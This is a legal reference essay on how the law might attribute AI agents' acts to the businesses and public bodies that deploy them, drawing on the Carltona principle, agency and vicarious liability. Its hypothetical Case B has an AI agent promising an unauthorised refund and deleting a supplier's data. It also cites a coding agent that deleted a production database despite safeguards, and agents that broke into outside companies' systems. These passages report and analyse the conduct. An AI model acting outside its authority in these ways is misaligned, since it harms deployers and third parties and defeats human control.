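# Attributing an AI agent's actions to the people and institutions that deploy it

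## What it means to attribute an AI agent's act to a person or institution

Attribution is the legal step of treating an act as the act of a particular person or institution. It usually goes unnoticed, as when a shop assistant's sale counts as the shop's or a tax official's signed assessment counts as the tax authority's. Attribution is harder when no human performed the act. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending a message, buying goods, deciding a claim or deleting a file. Businesses and public bodies now let agents take such actions without anyone reviewing each one before it takes effect. If an action binds or harms someone, a court may have to decide whose act it was.

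*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found no agreed definition of an AI agent. A rough definition is enough for legal purposes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, consulted a working group of more than twenty members of the country's legal community on the matter. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) identifies three features that matter for liability: the system works with little human intervention between instruction and outcome, plans its own steps, and can change things in the world.

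The deployer is the person or institution that puts an AI agent to work, as distinct from the developer who made it. Real supply chains involve more parties, and IMDA also counts toolmakers, platform providers, system builders and end users. In law, an agent is a person with power to act for another, who is called the principal. Most of the difficulty in attributing an AI agent's acts arises because it is not an agent in this legal sense.

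### Why the act needs a rule of attribution

A legal person is a human, company or public body that can hold rights and duties, be sued and be made to pay. AI systems are not legal persons. The Law Commission of England and Wales, the official law reform body, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant has to find a legal person who is liable for the harm. The Commission worries about "liability gaps", cases where no person is liable. It cautions that an AI system's autonomy can create such gaps but does not always do so. It also notes that some harms leave nobody liable even when only humans are involved, so a gap calls for reform only if it defeats the purpose of liability rules.

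Lawyers have faced a similar problem with companies, which have no hands or mind. In 1886 Lord Bramwell, an English judge, said that a fictitious person, such as a company, was "incapable of malice or of motive". By 1904 the courts had settled the opposite for civil claims, treating an employee's state of mind as the company's own. Lord Sumption recounted this history in *Bilta v Nazir* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case about carbon-trading fraud, and called a company "autonomous in law but not in fact" because its human agents make its decisions.

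A company can do something only if a rule counts someone's act as the company's. Lord Hoffmann set out these rules for the Privy Council, on an appeal from New Zealand, in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). The acts of the board, or for some purposes of the shareholders in general meeting, count as the company's. The rules of agency and vicarious liability add the acts of other people. Occasionally neither set of rules fits a statute, and the court has to interpret the statute to decide whose act or knowledge the legislature meant to count.

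Lord Sumption's company is autonomous in law but not in fact, whereas an AI agent has at least some autonomy in fact and none in law. This difference matters because each of Lord Hoffmann's rules leads back to a human who did the act or knew about it, and there may be no such person behind a particular act of an AI agent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concedes that a language model cannot consent to being anyone's agent, so the ordinary test for agency is not met. It still predicts that a court would hold the deployer bound, because the deployer configured the software, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting for a department. A 2026 Solicitors Journal survey of the case law on AI agents found no decision directly on point, though the related cases all focused on the people and companies around the software rather than the software itself.

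A few writers would rather make the AI system itself answerable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that liability for humans will often be too weak because they cannot control what the agent does, and that in those cases the law must punish and reward the AI directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) sees a case for legal personhood where an agent has become important to a fragile network. The standard reply, given at length in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), is that an AI system has no body to confine and no fear of a penalty. It also has no money unless somebody supplies it, so a victim's compensation would still depend on a person or institution.

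### Two running cases

Both are fictional, and both recur throughout.

In Case A, a benefits agency runs an AI agent that decides 10,000 payment suspensions a day. One in a hundred is wrong, and no official sees the individual suspensions.

In Case B, a retailer's AI agent deals with customers and suppliers. It promises a customer a refund that the retailer's policy does not allow, and later deletes a supplier's data. Both acts are plausible. IMDA cites a real case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite safeguards.

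### Whose act, who pays, who explains

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three different things here, and the answers need not point to the same person.

One question is whose act it was, which determines the act's legal effect. In Case A, only the office-holder or body that a statute empowers can stop a payment. If the agent's output does not count as their decision, there has been no decision, and the claimant's entitlement never lawfully stopped. In Case B, the answer determines whether the retailer owes the customer the refund. A suspension may be the agency's own decision and still be a bad one, which the claimant can then challenge as the agency's.

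A court can often decide who pays for harm without attributing the act to anyone. In Case B, the supplier can argue that the retailer was careless in giving the software permission to delete, whether or not the deletion was "the retailer's act". Attributing an act also does not guarantee compensation, since a court can set aside an unlawful suspension without awarding the claimant anything for the rent she missed in the meantime.

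An AI system cannot pay damages, so someone else has to bear any share of the fault assigned to it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, illustrates this with hypothetical figures. Suppose people put 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the deployer, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. If the deployer takes on the AI's entire share, the deployer's share rises to 55% and the victim's stays at 10%. If people instead scale up the other three shares until they total 100%, the split becomes roughly 12% victim, 47% deployer and 41% user. On a loss of £100,000, the victim would collect £90,000 in the first case and about £88,000 in the second, although her conduct was the same in both.

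Somebody must also explain the act and put it right. Hong Kong's banking regulator tells bank boards that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions", but that does not settle who compensates a customer, and the Solicitors Journal warns against confusing accountability with the duty to compensate. For a public body, whether the act stands can also depend on the explanation. The law firm Wiggin reports the Law Commission's point that public decision-makers must show they took only relevant factors into account, which they cannot do if nobody knows which factors the system used. The agency in Case A might accept all 10,000 suspensions as its own and offer to repay every mistake, but still be unable to defend any of the suspensions.

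Keeping these apart helps make sense of a dispute that otherwise looks like a contradiction. Blycha and colleagues write of a "legal attribution gap" that courts cannot close as fast as AI agents act. They are promoting a registry for AI agents that they designed, which is a reason to discount their alarm a little. But they can cite Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which told investors in November 2026 that it was unclear when an AI agent's actions would bind the user or the business deploying it. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found the law just as unclear about the agents that got into outside companies' systems that summer.

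The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior practitioners and academics, takes the opposing view. Its July 2026 statement concluded that English law can largely cope without a special regime, according to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). However, the statement covers only non-deliberate harm under private law, where the question is mostly who pays. Its conclusion therefore does not address Anthropic's concern, which was whose act it was, or the situation of the benefits claimant in Case A, which falls under public law. IMDA's group took a position in between. Most members thought contract and negligence could handle many cases, but expected claimants to have serious trouble proving them.

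### Why reviewing each act is not the assumed answer

In Case A, one per cent of the 10,000 daily suspensions are wrong, which is 100 a day, or 25,000 over a year of 250 working days. The obvious remedy, having an official check every suspension, would require a large staff. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a day's suspensions would need about 1,670 hours of work, or some 238 officials reading for seven hours each. Each would check 42 files a day and come across a wrong suspension about twice a week, and it is unclear how alert they would stay.

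Sampling takes less work. An official who checks 100 files at random each day will find one error on average, and will find none on more than a third of days (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). This is a decent way to estimate the error rate, but it doesn't help the other 99 people wrongly suspended each day. Even if a better agent cut the error rate to one in a thousand, there would still be ten wrong suspensions a day, and the agency still wouldn't know which ones they were.

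If 238 officials considered and decided each case, the decisions would be theirs, and the existing law for human officials would cover them without raising a new legal problem. The agency would also have little reason to run the agent. The hard case is a decision that no official considered, so each legal model needs to be tested on that.

Practitioners describe the same pressure. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), one insisted that a human must validate any change an agent makes to machinery settings, while others said that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and every decision. IMDA's group thought meaningful human review remained important but was getting harder to sustain. It suggested a graduated scheme in which people authorise significant actions and step in on routine ones only when a problem is flagged. This suits Case B fairly well, because deleting a supplier's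 data is presumably rare and hard to undo, and a court may find a retailer careless for letting software do it without approval. It suits Case A badly, because a suspension is routine for the agency but may be disastrous for the person who relied on the money.

### Five questions for every model

Traceability means that an outsider can start from a single act and find a person who must answer for it and a record that explains it. The search should start from a single act because the claimant whose payments have stopped knows about only one of the 10,000 suspensions.

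*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) separates attribution to a person into two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a definite legal principal. Without these links, it argues, there is nobody to sue even when everything an anonymous agent did is known. It also admits that a definite principal may be a straw one, a person who exists on paper but is not the party really responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) addresses the practical problem that the victim of a misbehaving agent may not know who deployed it, and proposes planting a marker that the company hosting the model can match to a customer account. In Cases A and B everyone knows who the deployer is, but the law is uncertain.

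Each legal model therefore faces the same five questions. They are this reference's own test, and no court or legislature has adopted them.

1. Does it name someone? An outsider should be able to tell from the rule which person or institution owns the act, without first having to reconstruct how the software works.
2. Does it still hold when the act was mistaken or unauthorised? Nobody litigates over the 9,900 correct suspensions. IMDA notes that courts can "look through" an AI agent to whoever gave the instructions while it follows them, and that the trouble begins when it departs from them, as the retailer's agent did.
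3. Does it need a human mind behind the act? Many rules turn on what somebody knew, intended or judged. In Case A no one formed any view about the individual claimant.
4. Does it give the injured person a remedy? That could be restored payments, an honoured refund or money for the lost data. A rule can name the right defendant and still leave the claimant with nothing to claim.
5. Does it produce a record that explains the act? A log showing that a payment stopped at 3.14 a.m. is no explanation. The agent's own written reasoning may not be one either, because, as IMDA cautions, such text does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

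### The models on offer

Six legal models could supply the missing rule. Judges or legislators made each one for a narrower purpose, so each mainly settles one of the three matters.

| Model | The rule | Mainly settles |
|---|---|---|
| Carltona principle | A departmental official who exercises a minister's power does so as the minister, without any formal delegation. | Whose act |
| Delegation | The holder of a power formally transfers its exercise to another person, who then acts in his or her own name. | Whose act |
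| Deeming provision | A statute declares that a decision made by a computer counts as the decision of a named office-holder or body. | Whose act |
| Agency | A legal agent binds the principal within actual authority, which the principal gave, or apparent authority, which the principal led an outsider to believe in. | Whose act |
| Vicarious liability (in the United States, respondeat superior) | One person, typically an employer, pays without being at fault for a wrong that another person, typically an employee, commits. | Who pays |
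| Non-delegable duty | The holder of a duty to see that others take care still bears it when someone or something else does the work. | Who pays |

Only the deeming provision was written with computers in mind. Vicarious liability is the most obviously difficult to apply to them, since it presupposes that another person committed the wrong. Non-delegable duties came into the discussion late. *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists them among the subjects on which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expanded its analysis between the draft and the final statement. None of the six is mainly meant to explain the act, so a claimant who wants reasons will usually have to rely on some other rule that imposes a duty to give them.

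## The Carltona principle for human officials, from 1943

Statutes usually give a government power to a minister, but civil servants make most of the decisions under it. The Carltona principle makes those decisions lawful by treating them as the minister's own, even if the minister never knew of them. The name comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1943. Australian courts have since adopted the principle.

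### The requisition of a factory

Wartime regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property. The First Commissioner was the Minister of Works and Planning, but an assistant secretary, a civil servant in the ministry, decided to requisition a factory. Lord Kerr recounted these facts in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). The order was challenged on the ground that a commissioner should have made it personally.

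Lord Greene, the presiding judge, rejected the challenge for two reasons, which later cases separate. The first was necessity, because ministers have far too many functions to attend to each personally. Ministries had already made thousands of requisitions, and the regulation could not have meant that a minister must consider every one.

His other reason was that the minister has to answer to Parliament for anything officials do under his authority. A minister who gave important work to someone too junior to do it competently would have to answer for that as well, and anyone with a complaint about that choice should take it to Parliament.

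Necessity explains why someone other than the minister must be able to decide, and accountability explains why that person should be a departmental official rather than, say, a contractor. The minister can instruct the official and has to defend the result. But accountability alone would not show that Parliament wanted officials to take a handful of very grave decisions each year, since a minister could make those personally.

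### How it differs from delegation

The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), a briefing for government bodies, contrasts the Carltona principle with delegation. A delegation is normally made under an express power in the statute, through a written instrument that identifies the delegates by name or position. Delegates use their own judgement and sign in their own names, and the decision is legally theirs. The person who delegated the power can issue guidelines but cannot dictate the outcome, unless the statute allows it.

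Under the Carltona principle, the official is not a separate decision-maker. The official acts in the minister's name, may not need a written instrument, and must follow the minister's instructions. Jenkins J said in 1949 that the act is equally the minister's whether the minister does it personally or through officials. Lord Reed quoted him with approval in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), usually called *Bourgass*. He added that the principle is not agency in the private-law sense either.

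Australian law is less clear-cut on both points. Its Acts Interpretation Act treats a delegate's act as the delegator's for the purposes of the relevant statute, so a disappointed applicant cannot ask the delegator to decide again. Australian lawyers also sometimes describe a Carltona authorisation as a form of agency. A private agent's authority might lapse when the person who gave it leaves office, so the description could affect whether an authorisation remains valid. In 2003 the Full Federal Court held that an authorisation under the tax legislation survived such a departure, and it declined to apply the general law of agency.

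Suppose human officials in a minister's department made the suspensions in Case A. If they were delegates, each suspension would be the decision of the official who made it. Under the Carltona principle, each would be the minister's decision, so a claimant could challenge it without finding out which official had handled her file.

### Which officials can act for the minister

In *Oladehinde v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1990), the House of Lords considered the cases of two men facing deportation. Mr Oladehinde, a Nigerian student, had taken jobs in breach of his conditions of entry. Mr Alexander, from St Vincent, had overstayed. In each case an immigration officer interviewed the man and then telephoned an immigration inspector, who decided on the Home Secretary's behalf to deport him.

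The Home Secretary had given inspectors this task only in August 1988. He chose 14 long-serving inspectors from the 52. The two who decided these cases had 24 and 22 years' experience. They held the same grade as the Home Office staff who had previously made such decisions, and they could not decide cases in which they had been involved as immigration officers.

The two men argued that immigration officers held their own statutory office and so were outside the department. Lord Griffiths disagreed, because immigration officers were Home Office civil servants to whom an Act had assigned some specific duties. The same Act contained three provisions that expressly excluded people acting under the Home Secretary's authority, and he was very reluctant to imply a fourth.

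He required that the work not conflict with the official's own statutory duties and that it suit the official's grade and experience. Lord Greene had said that complaints about officials being too junior were a matter for Parliament, but by 1990 judges were willing to consider such complaints themselves. Lord Reed later confirmed that a minister's authorisation of officials must meet the common law's requirements of rationality and fairness.

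The Carltona principle turned out not to cover prison governors. In 2010 Kamel Bourgass spent nearly eight months in solitary confinement, with one day's break, and Tanvir Hussain spent nearly six. The Prison Rules allowed a governor to segregate a prisoner for 72 hours. Longer segregation needed authority from the Secretary of State, the senior minister in charge of the department, who could grant up to 14 days at a time. In practice, managers inside the prison signed the renewals. The government argued that, under the Carltona principle, their decisions were the Secretary of State's.

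The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. A governor holds an independent statutory office, has legal custody of the prisoners, and exercises some powers that ministers cannot interfere with. The House of Lords had held in 1988 that a minister could not tell a governor how to decide a disciplinary charge. Lord Reed reasoned that a minister who cannot direct a decision cannot be constitutionally responsible for it, which removes the basis of the principle. Necessity could not justify applying the principle without that accountability, so he did not need to consider how many segregation decisions there were.

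He also relied on the purpose of the rule. Parliament's scheme required outside authority after 72 hours to protect the prisoner from the prison's own management, and that protection would be worthless if the prison could give itself the authority. The segregation of both men after the first 72 hours was therefore unlawful.

The government had also relied on earlier cases about officials of the Benefits Agency and the Highways Agency. Lord Reed replied that those cases rested on evidence of how each agency related to its department, and that he had no such evidence about prisons. The agency in Case A might also have to produce such evidence, even if humans made all its decisions.

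### When the minister must decide personally

Parliament can require a minister to take a decision in person, and some statutes say so expressly. Where a statute does not, judges have disagreed about how much the seriousness of the decision matters. In a 1976 case about winding up a company, Brightman J held that seriousness was legally irrelevant. A minister might handle a serious matter personally for political reasons, but the law did not require it. In *Doody* (1993), the Court of Appeal took seriousness into account but still allowed junior ministers to set the minimum terms of life prisoners. The Home Office had considered 274 such cases in 1990.

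*Adams* arose from internment, the detention of suspects in Northern Ireland without trial. A 1972 Order let the Secretary of State make an interim custody order against a suspected terrorist. A separate paragraph required a Secretary of State, Minister of State or Under Secretary of State to sign it. In July 1973 a Minister of State (a junior minister) signed the order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. Adams twice tried to escape and received prison sentences for both attempts.

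In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion, released under the rule opening government papers after thirty years. In it, the Attorney General's legal adviser concluded that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered the matter personally. Both sides in the appeal agreed to assume that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had not done so.

The UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions. Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording of the legislation, which dealt separately with making an order and signing it, and described the document to be signed as an order "of the Secretary of State". He also relied on the gravity of detaining someone without trial, possibly indefinitely. He saw no sign that delegation was necessary, since Merlyn Rees, Secretary of State from March 1974, had considered every order himself. The order was invalid even though the Minister of State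 who made it answered to Parliament at least as directly as any civil servant.

Lord Kerr also doubted that courts should presume the principle applies unless the statute excludes it. He provisionally thought they should consider the framework of the legislation, its language and the gravity of the power, with no presumption either way. He left the point open because the wording of the 1972 Order was clear enough to displace any presumption.

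*The Gerry Adams judgment*, by the barristers' set Landmark Chambers, suggests that government had perhaps generally assumed that officials could act unless a statute clearly said otherwise, and might now have to think again. The legal scholar Paul Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona?*, read Lord Kerr as casting doubt on whether the principle still applies. That doubt was limited, because Lord Kerr accepted that Parliament legislates with the principle in mind and did not disturb earlier decisions that had let junior ministers extend a suspect's detention or revoke a prisoner's licence.

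Lord Howell, the last surviving member of the ministerial team that had run the system under Whitelaw, was much harsher in *The Supreme Court’s misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020), where he endorsed an earlier critique by Richard Ekins and Sir Stephen Laws. In his view, whoever signed an order made it, and the signature clause existed to show the police whose signature was enough. Whitelaw often had to be in London for Parliament or Cabinet, so the junior minister on duty in Belfast had to be able to act. Howell also recalled that there were many orders.

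The best reply, from the judgment itself, is that if a Minister of State could make the order, it is hard to see why the text called it the Secretary of State's. Howell answers that junior ministers signed in the Secretary of State's name, as is ordinary practice in departments, and that reading is also reasonable. He may well be right that the court underestimated the burden, because what Rees managed in 1974 does not show what the drafters expected in 1972. But the court had no evidence that the task was too much for Whitelaw, and Howell gave no figures to support his recollection.

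### The principle in Australia

The High Court of Australia extended the principle below ministers in *O'Reilly v State Bank of Victoria Commissioners* (1983). The Commissioner of Taxation had formally delegated to Deputy Commissioners his power to demand information and documents, and they had authorised members of their staff to use it. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, a majority of the court upheld the arrangement because nobody could expect the Commissioner or a deputy to deal personally with millions of assessments, and because the power to delegate did not rule out less formal authorisation.

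A tax commissioner is one step further from Parliament than a minister. Wilson J described a department head as accountable to the responsible minister for work that others do in the department head's name. The commissioner was still accountable to Parliament, but only through the minister, and the argument rested mostly on necessity.

Federal Court judges have since asked for proof of necessity where a power could harm individuals. In 2008 Tracey J found no evidence that the head of the Australian Crime Commission passed information to other agencies too often for him or a senior delegate to make each decision. In 1997 Wilcox J refused to let immigration officials approve English-language tests on their minister's behalf, partly because the minister could have formally delegated the power.

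In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), Mason J said that some powers are too central to a statute for officials to exercise on the minister's behalf. The case also shows how much a minister who decides personally still depends on officials. According to a case note of the same name in the Federal Law Review, a mining company had told earlier ministers that a valuable uranium deposit lay within land under an Aboriginal land claim. A new minister approved the grant of the land after reading a departmental summary that mentioned neither the deposit nor the company's submissions. The company won in the High Court, which held that the minister had been bound to consider its information, so his decision was defective even though his department had left the information out.

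The strictest case is the High Court of Australia's *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023). A section of the Migration Act lets the minister replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant, if the minister thinks this is in the public interest. Only the minister "personally" may use the power, and the minister has no duty to consider using it. In 2016 the minister told officials to refer only requests they assessed as having unique or exceptional circumstances. Officials closed the requests of Mr Davis and another applicant without referring them.

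The court held, by six to one, that the officials had no power to do this. Three of the judges said that "personally" excluded both delegation and officials acting on the minister's behalf. Deciding whether a case was exceptional was close to deciding what was in the public interest, and the Act reserved that judgement to the minister. The minister could instead have used objective criteria to rule out classes of case in advance.

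Steward J dissented. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Guidelines for referring cases to the Minister under the Migration Act 1958* (2023), he thought the instructions merely helped the minister choose what to read, and that applicants had no right to have their requests considered. He also called the court's declaration useless because it could not make the minister look at the requests again. Three majority judges replied that the declaration had some value, since the requests no longer counted as finalised. Daly, in *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*, saw a clash between first principles and the realities of mass administration, but noted that no judge objected to sorting requests as such.

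### The minister's decision, but who took it?

Where the principle applies, the decision is the minister's, even when the official has made a mistake. But somebody still has to make the decision. Bourgass's case drew on *Hague*, a challenge to an earlier version of the same prison rule. In *Hague*, a regional director had automatically authorised continued segregation on the Secretary of State's behalf. The Court of Appeal held that this was unlawful because the power required a genuine exercise of discretion in each case. When Lord Greene set out the principle in 1943, he had no reason to ask whether anything other than a person could exercise such discretion.

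An outsider may not be able to find out who that person was. The Australian Government Solicitor advises that an official acting under a Carltona authorisation does not strictly have to give their own name, although doing so is good practice. For routine powers, the department's settled practice may also be enough, without a written instrument, to show that the official had authority.

In *Oladehinde* the two men suspected that the immigration officers had made the decisions and the inspectors had only approved them by telephone. The inspectors swore that they had received full oral reports and decided for themselves. Nobody applied to cross-examine them, so the court accepted their word. Lord Griffiths admitted to some unease and would have preferred the decision-maker to have a written report.

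A signed form does not always help much either. The renewals in *Bourgass* identified the officer responsible, but one from September 2010 gave a pending investigation into an assault as the reason. The police had dropped Bourgass as a suspect in May, and the prison was not investigating.

The record in Adams's case was even less complete. The judgment does not name the minister who signed the order, and Howell could not say whether the signature was his. He recalled that junior ministers often consulted Whitelaw by telephone or message, without necessarily keeping a note, but he was certain that Whitelaw had approved this detention. If so, the order may have met even the Supreme Court's test, and the convictions were quashed because nobody could show that it did.

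## Agency and vicarious liability as made for human agents

Companies and traders also act mostly through other people, and the common law has two main sets of rules for the consequences. Agency covers contracts and other legal steps, and vicarious liability covers wrongs. Both are older than the Carltona principle, and judges developed them for humans, who can agree to do a job, misunderstand it, or use it as cover for something else.

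### How an agency begins

The standard American account is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, and its Restatements summarise case law but do not bind courts. Under section 1.01, an agency exists when a principal shows that they want the agent to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees. English law has much the same concept.

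Kleinberger (2011) notes in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* that the consent needed to create an agency relationship can be informal or implied, so nobody has to sign anything. But the principal must have a right to give the agent instructions, and the agent must be acting for the principal. A wholesaler who buys a manufacturer's goods and resells them at a profit is not the manufacturer's agent, because the wholesaler is trading for itself.

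Under section 3.05 of the Restatement, any person can ordinarily be an agent. The agent's legal capacity mainly affects the agent's own duties and liabilities. A child could therefore bind an adult principal to a contract that would not have bound the child. But the section refers to a "person", which is the first difficulty in applying it to software.

If the law requires the principal to perform an act personally, an agent's performance does not count. Similarly, the Australian minister's officials in *Davis* could not exercise a power that Parliament had reserved to the minister.

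### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. Section 2.02 extends this to acts that the principal's words or conduct imply. Open Casebook, an online collection of American teaching materials, gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The repairer does not need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but the request does not authorize the repairer to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

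Apparent authority protects outsiders, who usually cannot see the agent's instructions. Under section 2.03, it exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. A salesman's own assurance that he may give a 40% discount is not enough, but his job title or the company's record of honouring his earlier discounts might be. Apparent authority can also outlast the job, so a dismissed manager may still be able to bind the company in a deal with a regular customer whom nobody has told about the dismissal.

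Actual authority depends partly on what the agent believes, whereas apparent authority depends on the principal's conduct and the third party's belief. The Restatement recognises apparent authority in "an agent or other actor", so even someone who never agreed to be an agent can have it.

Under section 2.05, a person who did nothing to suggest that another had authority may still be liable for carelessly allowing an outsider to believe it, or for knowing about the belief and taking no reasonable steps to correct it. The outsider must show that he or she justifiably relied on the belief and suffered a loss as a result.

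A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. Under section 4.01, the act then has the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The principal can ratify by saying so, or by conduct that reasonably implies consent, such as keeping goods the agent bought. In general, the principal must know the material facts and must accept or reject the transaction as a whole.

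Suppose the retailer in Case B employs a human buyer who may spend up to £5,000 on an order. She orders £8,000 of shelving from a supplier who has filled her orders for years and has never heard of the limit. She knows the order exceeds her limit, so she has no actual authority to place it. (She might have actual authority if her managers had paid several earlier orders of £7,000 without complaint, because she could then reasonably believe that they no longer enforced the limit.) Even without actual authority, she probably has apparent authority, because the retailer made her its buyer and paid for her previous orders. If she does, the retailer owes the supplier £8,000.

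If the supplier had known about the limit, it could not reasonably have believed that she had authority, and the retailer would owe nothing unless it ratified the order. If a manager knew the price and put the shelving up in the shops, that would probably ratify the order. The retailer could not keep the shelving and insist on paying only £5,000.

Whatever happens with the supplier, the buyer has broken her duty to the retailer. An agent must stay within her actual authority and obey lawful instructions. She must also be loyal, which rules out taking secret benefits from suppliers or using the principal's confidential information for herself. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes such duties as the inward-looking side of agency, as opposed to its effects on outsiders. These duties allow the retailer to recover its loss from the buyer and give her a reason to respect the limit. If an agent has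 neither actual nor apparent authority and the principal does not ratify, an outsider she misled can usually sue her personally for claiming authority she lacked.

### Paying for another person's wrong

A tort is a civil wrong such as negligence or battery, and people are normally liable in tort only for breaking their own duties. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), Lord Sumption called vicarious liability the one true exception at common law. An employer held vicariously liable has committed no tort, and may not even have owed the duty that the employee broke.

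In a 2012 case about abuse at a Catholic boys' school, usually called *Christian Brothers*, Lord Phillips listed five reasons for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The employer is more likely to have money or insurance. The employee was acting on the employer's behalf, and probably as part of its business. The employer created the risk by giving the employee the work, and it had some control over the employee. Lord Reed later gave little independent weight to money and control. He said that control now means being able to direct what the person does rather than how, though a defendant without even that much control might escape liability.

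In vicarious liability cases, a claimant must first show a qualifying relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer, and then a close enough link between the wrong and the wrongdoer's work. In English courts, employment or a relationship "akin to employment" meets the first requirement. The members of the religious order in *Christian Brothers* met it although they had taken vows instead of signing contracts with the order. So did a prisoner who dropped a bag of rice on a member of staff while working in a prison kitchen.

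In a 2025 case about a sheriff, a Scottish judge, the UK Supreme Court refused to make the Crown vicariously liable, because the government does not control how sheriffs perform their judicial functions. For a similar reason, Lord Reed had earlier held that the Carltona principle does not cover prison governors.

### Independent contractors

An independent contractor is in business on his or her own account. Since at least 1840, English judges have generally refused to hold customers liable for a contractor's torts. One judge pointed out that otherwise anyone who hired a coach would be liable for the driver's torts.

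By 2020, the wider test had arguably replaced this rule. In *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants*, the bank had sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations in the 1970s and early 1980s. According to 1 Crown Office Row (2020), the barristers' chambers whose members represented the claimants, 126 people sought damages for sexual assaults during these examinations. The doctor had died, so they sued the bank.

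The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the forms, but the doctor saw the applicants at his house, received a fee for each report and could refuse any examination. Lady Hale compared him to the company that cleaned the bank's windows and the auditors who checked its books. The court unanimously held that the contractor rule still applied (Redmond and Cross, 2020, *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor*). If someone is clearly running an independent business, a judge need not consider Lord Phillips's five factors.

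*Burger v Risk Solutions BG Ltd* (2026) shows how this can leave a claimant without compensation. Two door supervisors at a Wetherspoon pub restrained Stephanus Burger so violently that they dislocated his hip. They had worked at the pub for years, but their employer was a security company, Risk Solutions, which no longer existed by the time of trial and had left no valid insurance. A judge awarded Mr Burger £69,775 against Wetherspoon, but the Court of Appeal overturned the award. Lord Justice Bean agreed "with regret".

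Mr Burger argued that the court should look at how the doormen themselves fitted into the pub. The court gave more weight to the relationship between Wetherspoon and Risk Solutions, because Risk Solutions was a genuine contractor carrying out its contract through its own staff. Wetherspoon could ask for a doorman to be replaced, but that did not amount to day-to-day control.

A customer can still be liable if it effectively takes over the contractor's staff. In *Hawley* (2006), a security firm employed a nightclub's doormen, but the club's manager told them where to stand and whom to admit, and they wore the club's uniform. When one of them committed an assault, the club was vicariously liable and the security firm was not. Liability shifts from the formal employer to the customer only when the customer has a good deal of actual control over the staff.

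### The link between the wrong and the work

The UK Supreme Court decided *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023) on the link between the wrong and the work. Mark Sewell, an elder of the congregation, raped a member, Mrs B, at his home in 1990. She and her husband were close friends of Sewell and his wife, and the two couples had been evangelising door to door earlier that day. Mrs B had gone to speak to Sewell about his depression. His father, also an elder, had told her that he needed support, and without that instruction and Sewell's position as an elder she would have ended the friendship.

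The organisation assigned work to its elders, appointed and removed them, and placed them in a hierarchy, so the court readily found the relationship akin to employment. But the wrong also had to be so closely connected with what Sewell was authorised to do that the court could fairly regard it as done in the course of his role. He was not doing an elder's work at the time, and the court found that he was mainly abusing his position as a friend. His role explained why Mrs B was there, but that did not make the connection close enough. The court unanimously overturned a £62,000 award, adding that an organisation's ability to pay was no reason to extend its liability.

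In an 1834 case, Baron Parke said that a master was not liable for a servant "going on a frolic of his own", which became the traditional phrase for an employee acting outside the job. The Restatement similarly excludes from vicarious liability an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In a modern English case, Comsure reports, the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for a disgruntled employee's leak of payroll data in 2014.

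An employee can exceed instructions without being on a frolic. A doorman who uses too much force while removing a customer may be breaking a clear rule, but he is still doing his job, though badly. If an employer could avoid liability by forbidding torts, it would almost never be liable. The American wording makes the employee's purpose important. English judges also consider purpose, but as part of the wider question of how closely the wrong was connected to the work.

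### Australia keeps to employment

*Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a Catholic priest who sexually abused a child in 1971 during pastoral visits to the family's home. Such visits were an integral part of his role, and church law allowed the diocese to control him, but he was neither its employee nor its legal agent. The Victorian courts had held the diocese liable because his relationship with it was akin to employment.

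The High Court unanimously allowed the diocese's appeal, and most of the judges confined vicarious liability to employment. They accepted that the result might seem harsh and that the relationship resembled employment in some respects, but they thought a wider test would be too uncertain and that any extension was for Parliament. Justice Gleeson disagreed with that limit and called the case "a missed opportunity", but she still found for the diocese because the priest had only taken advantage of his role.

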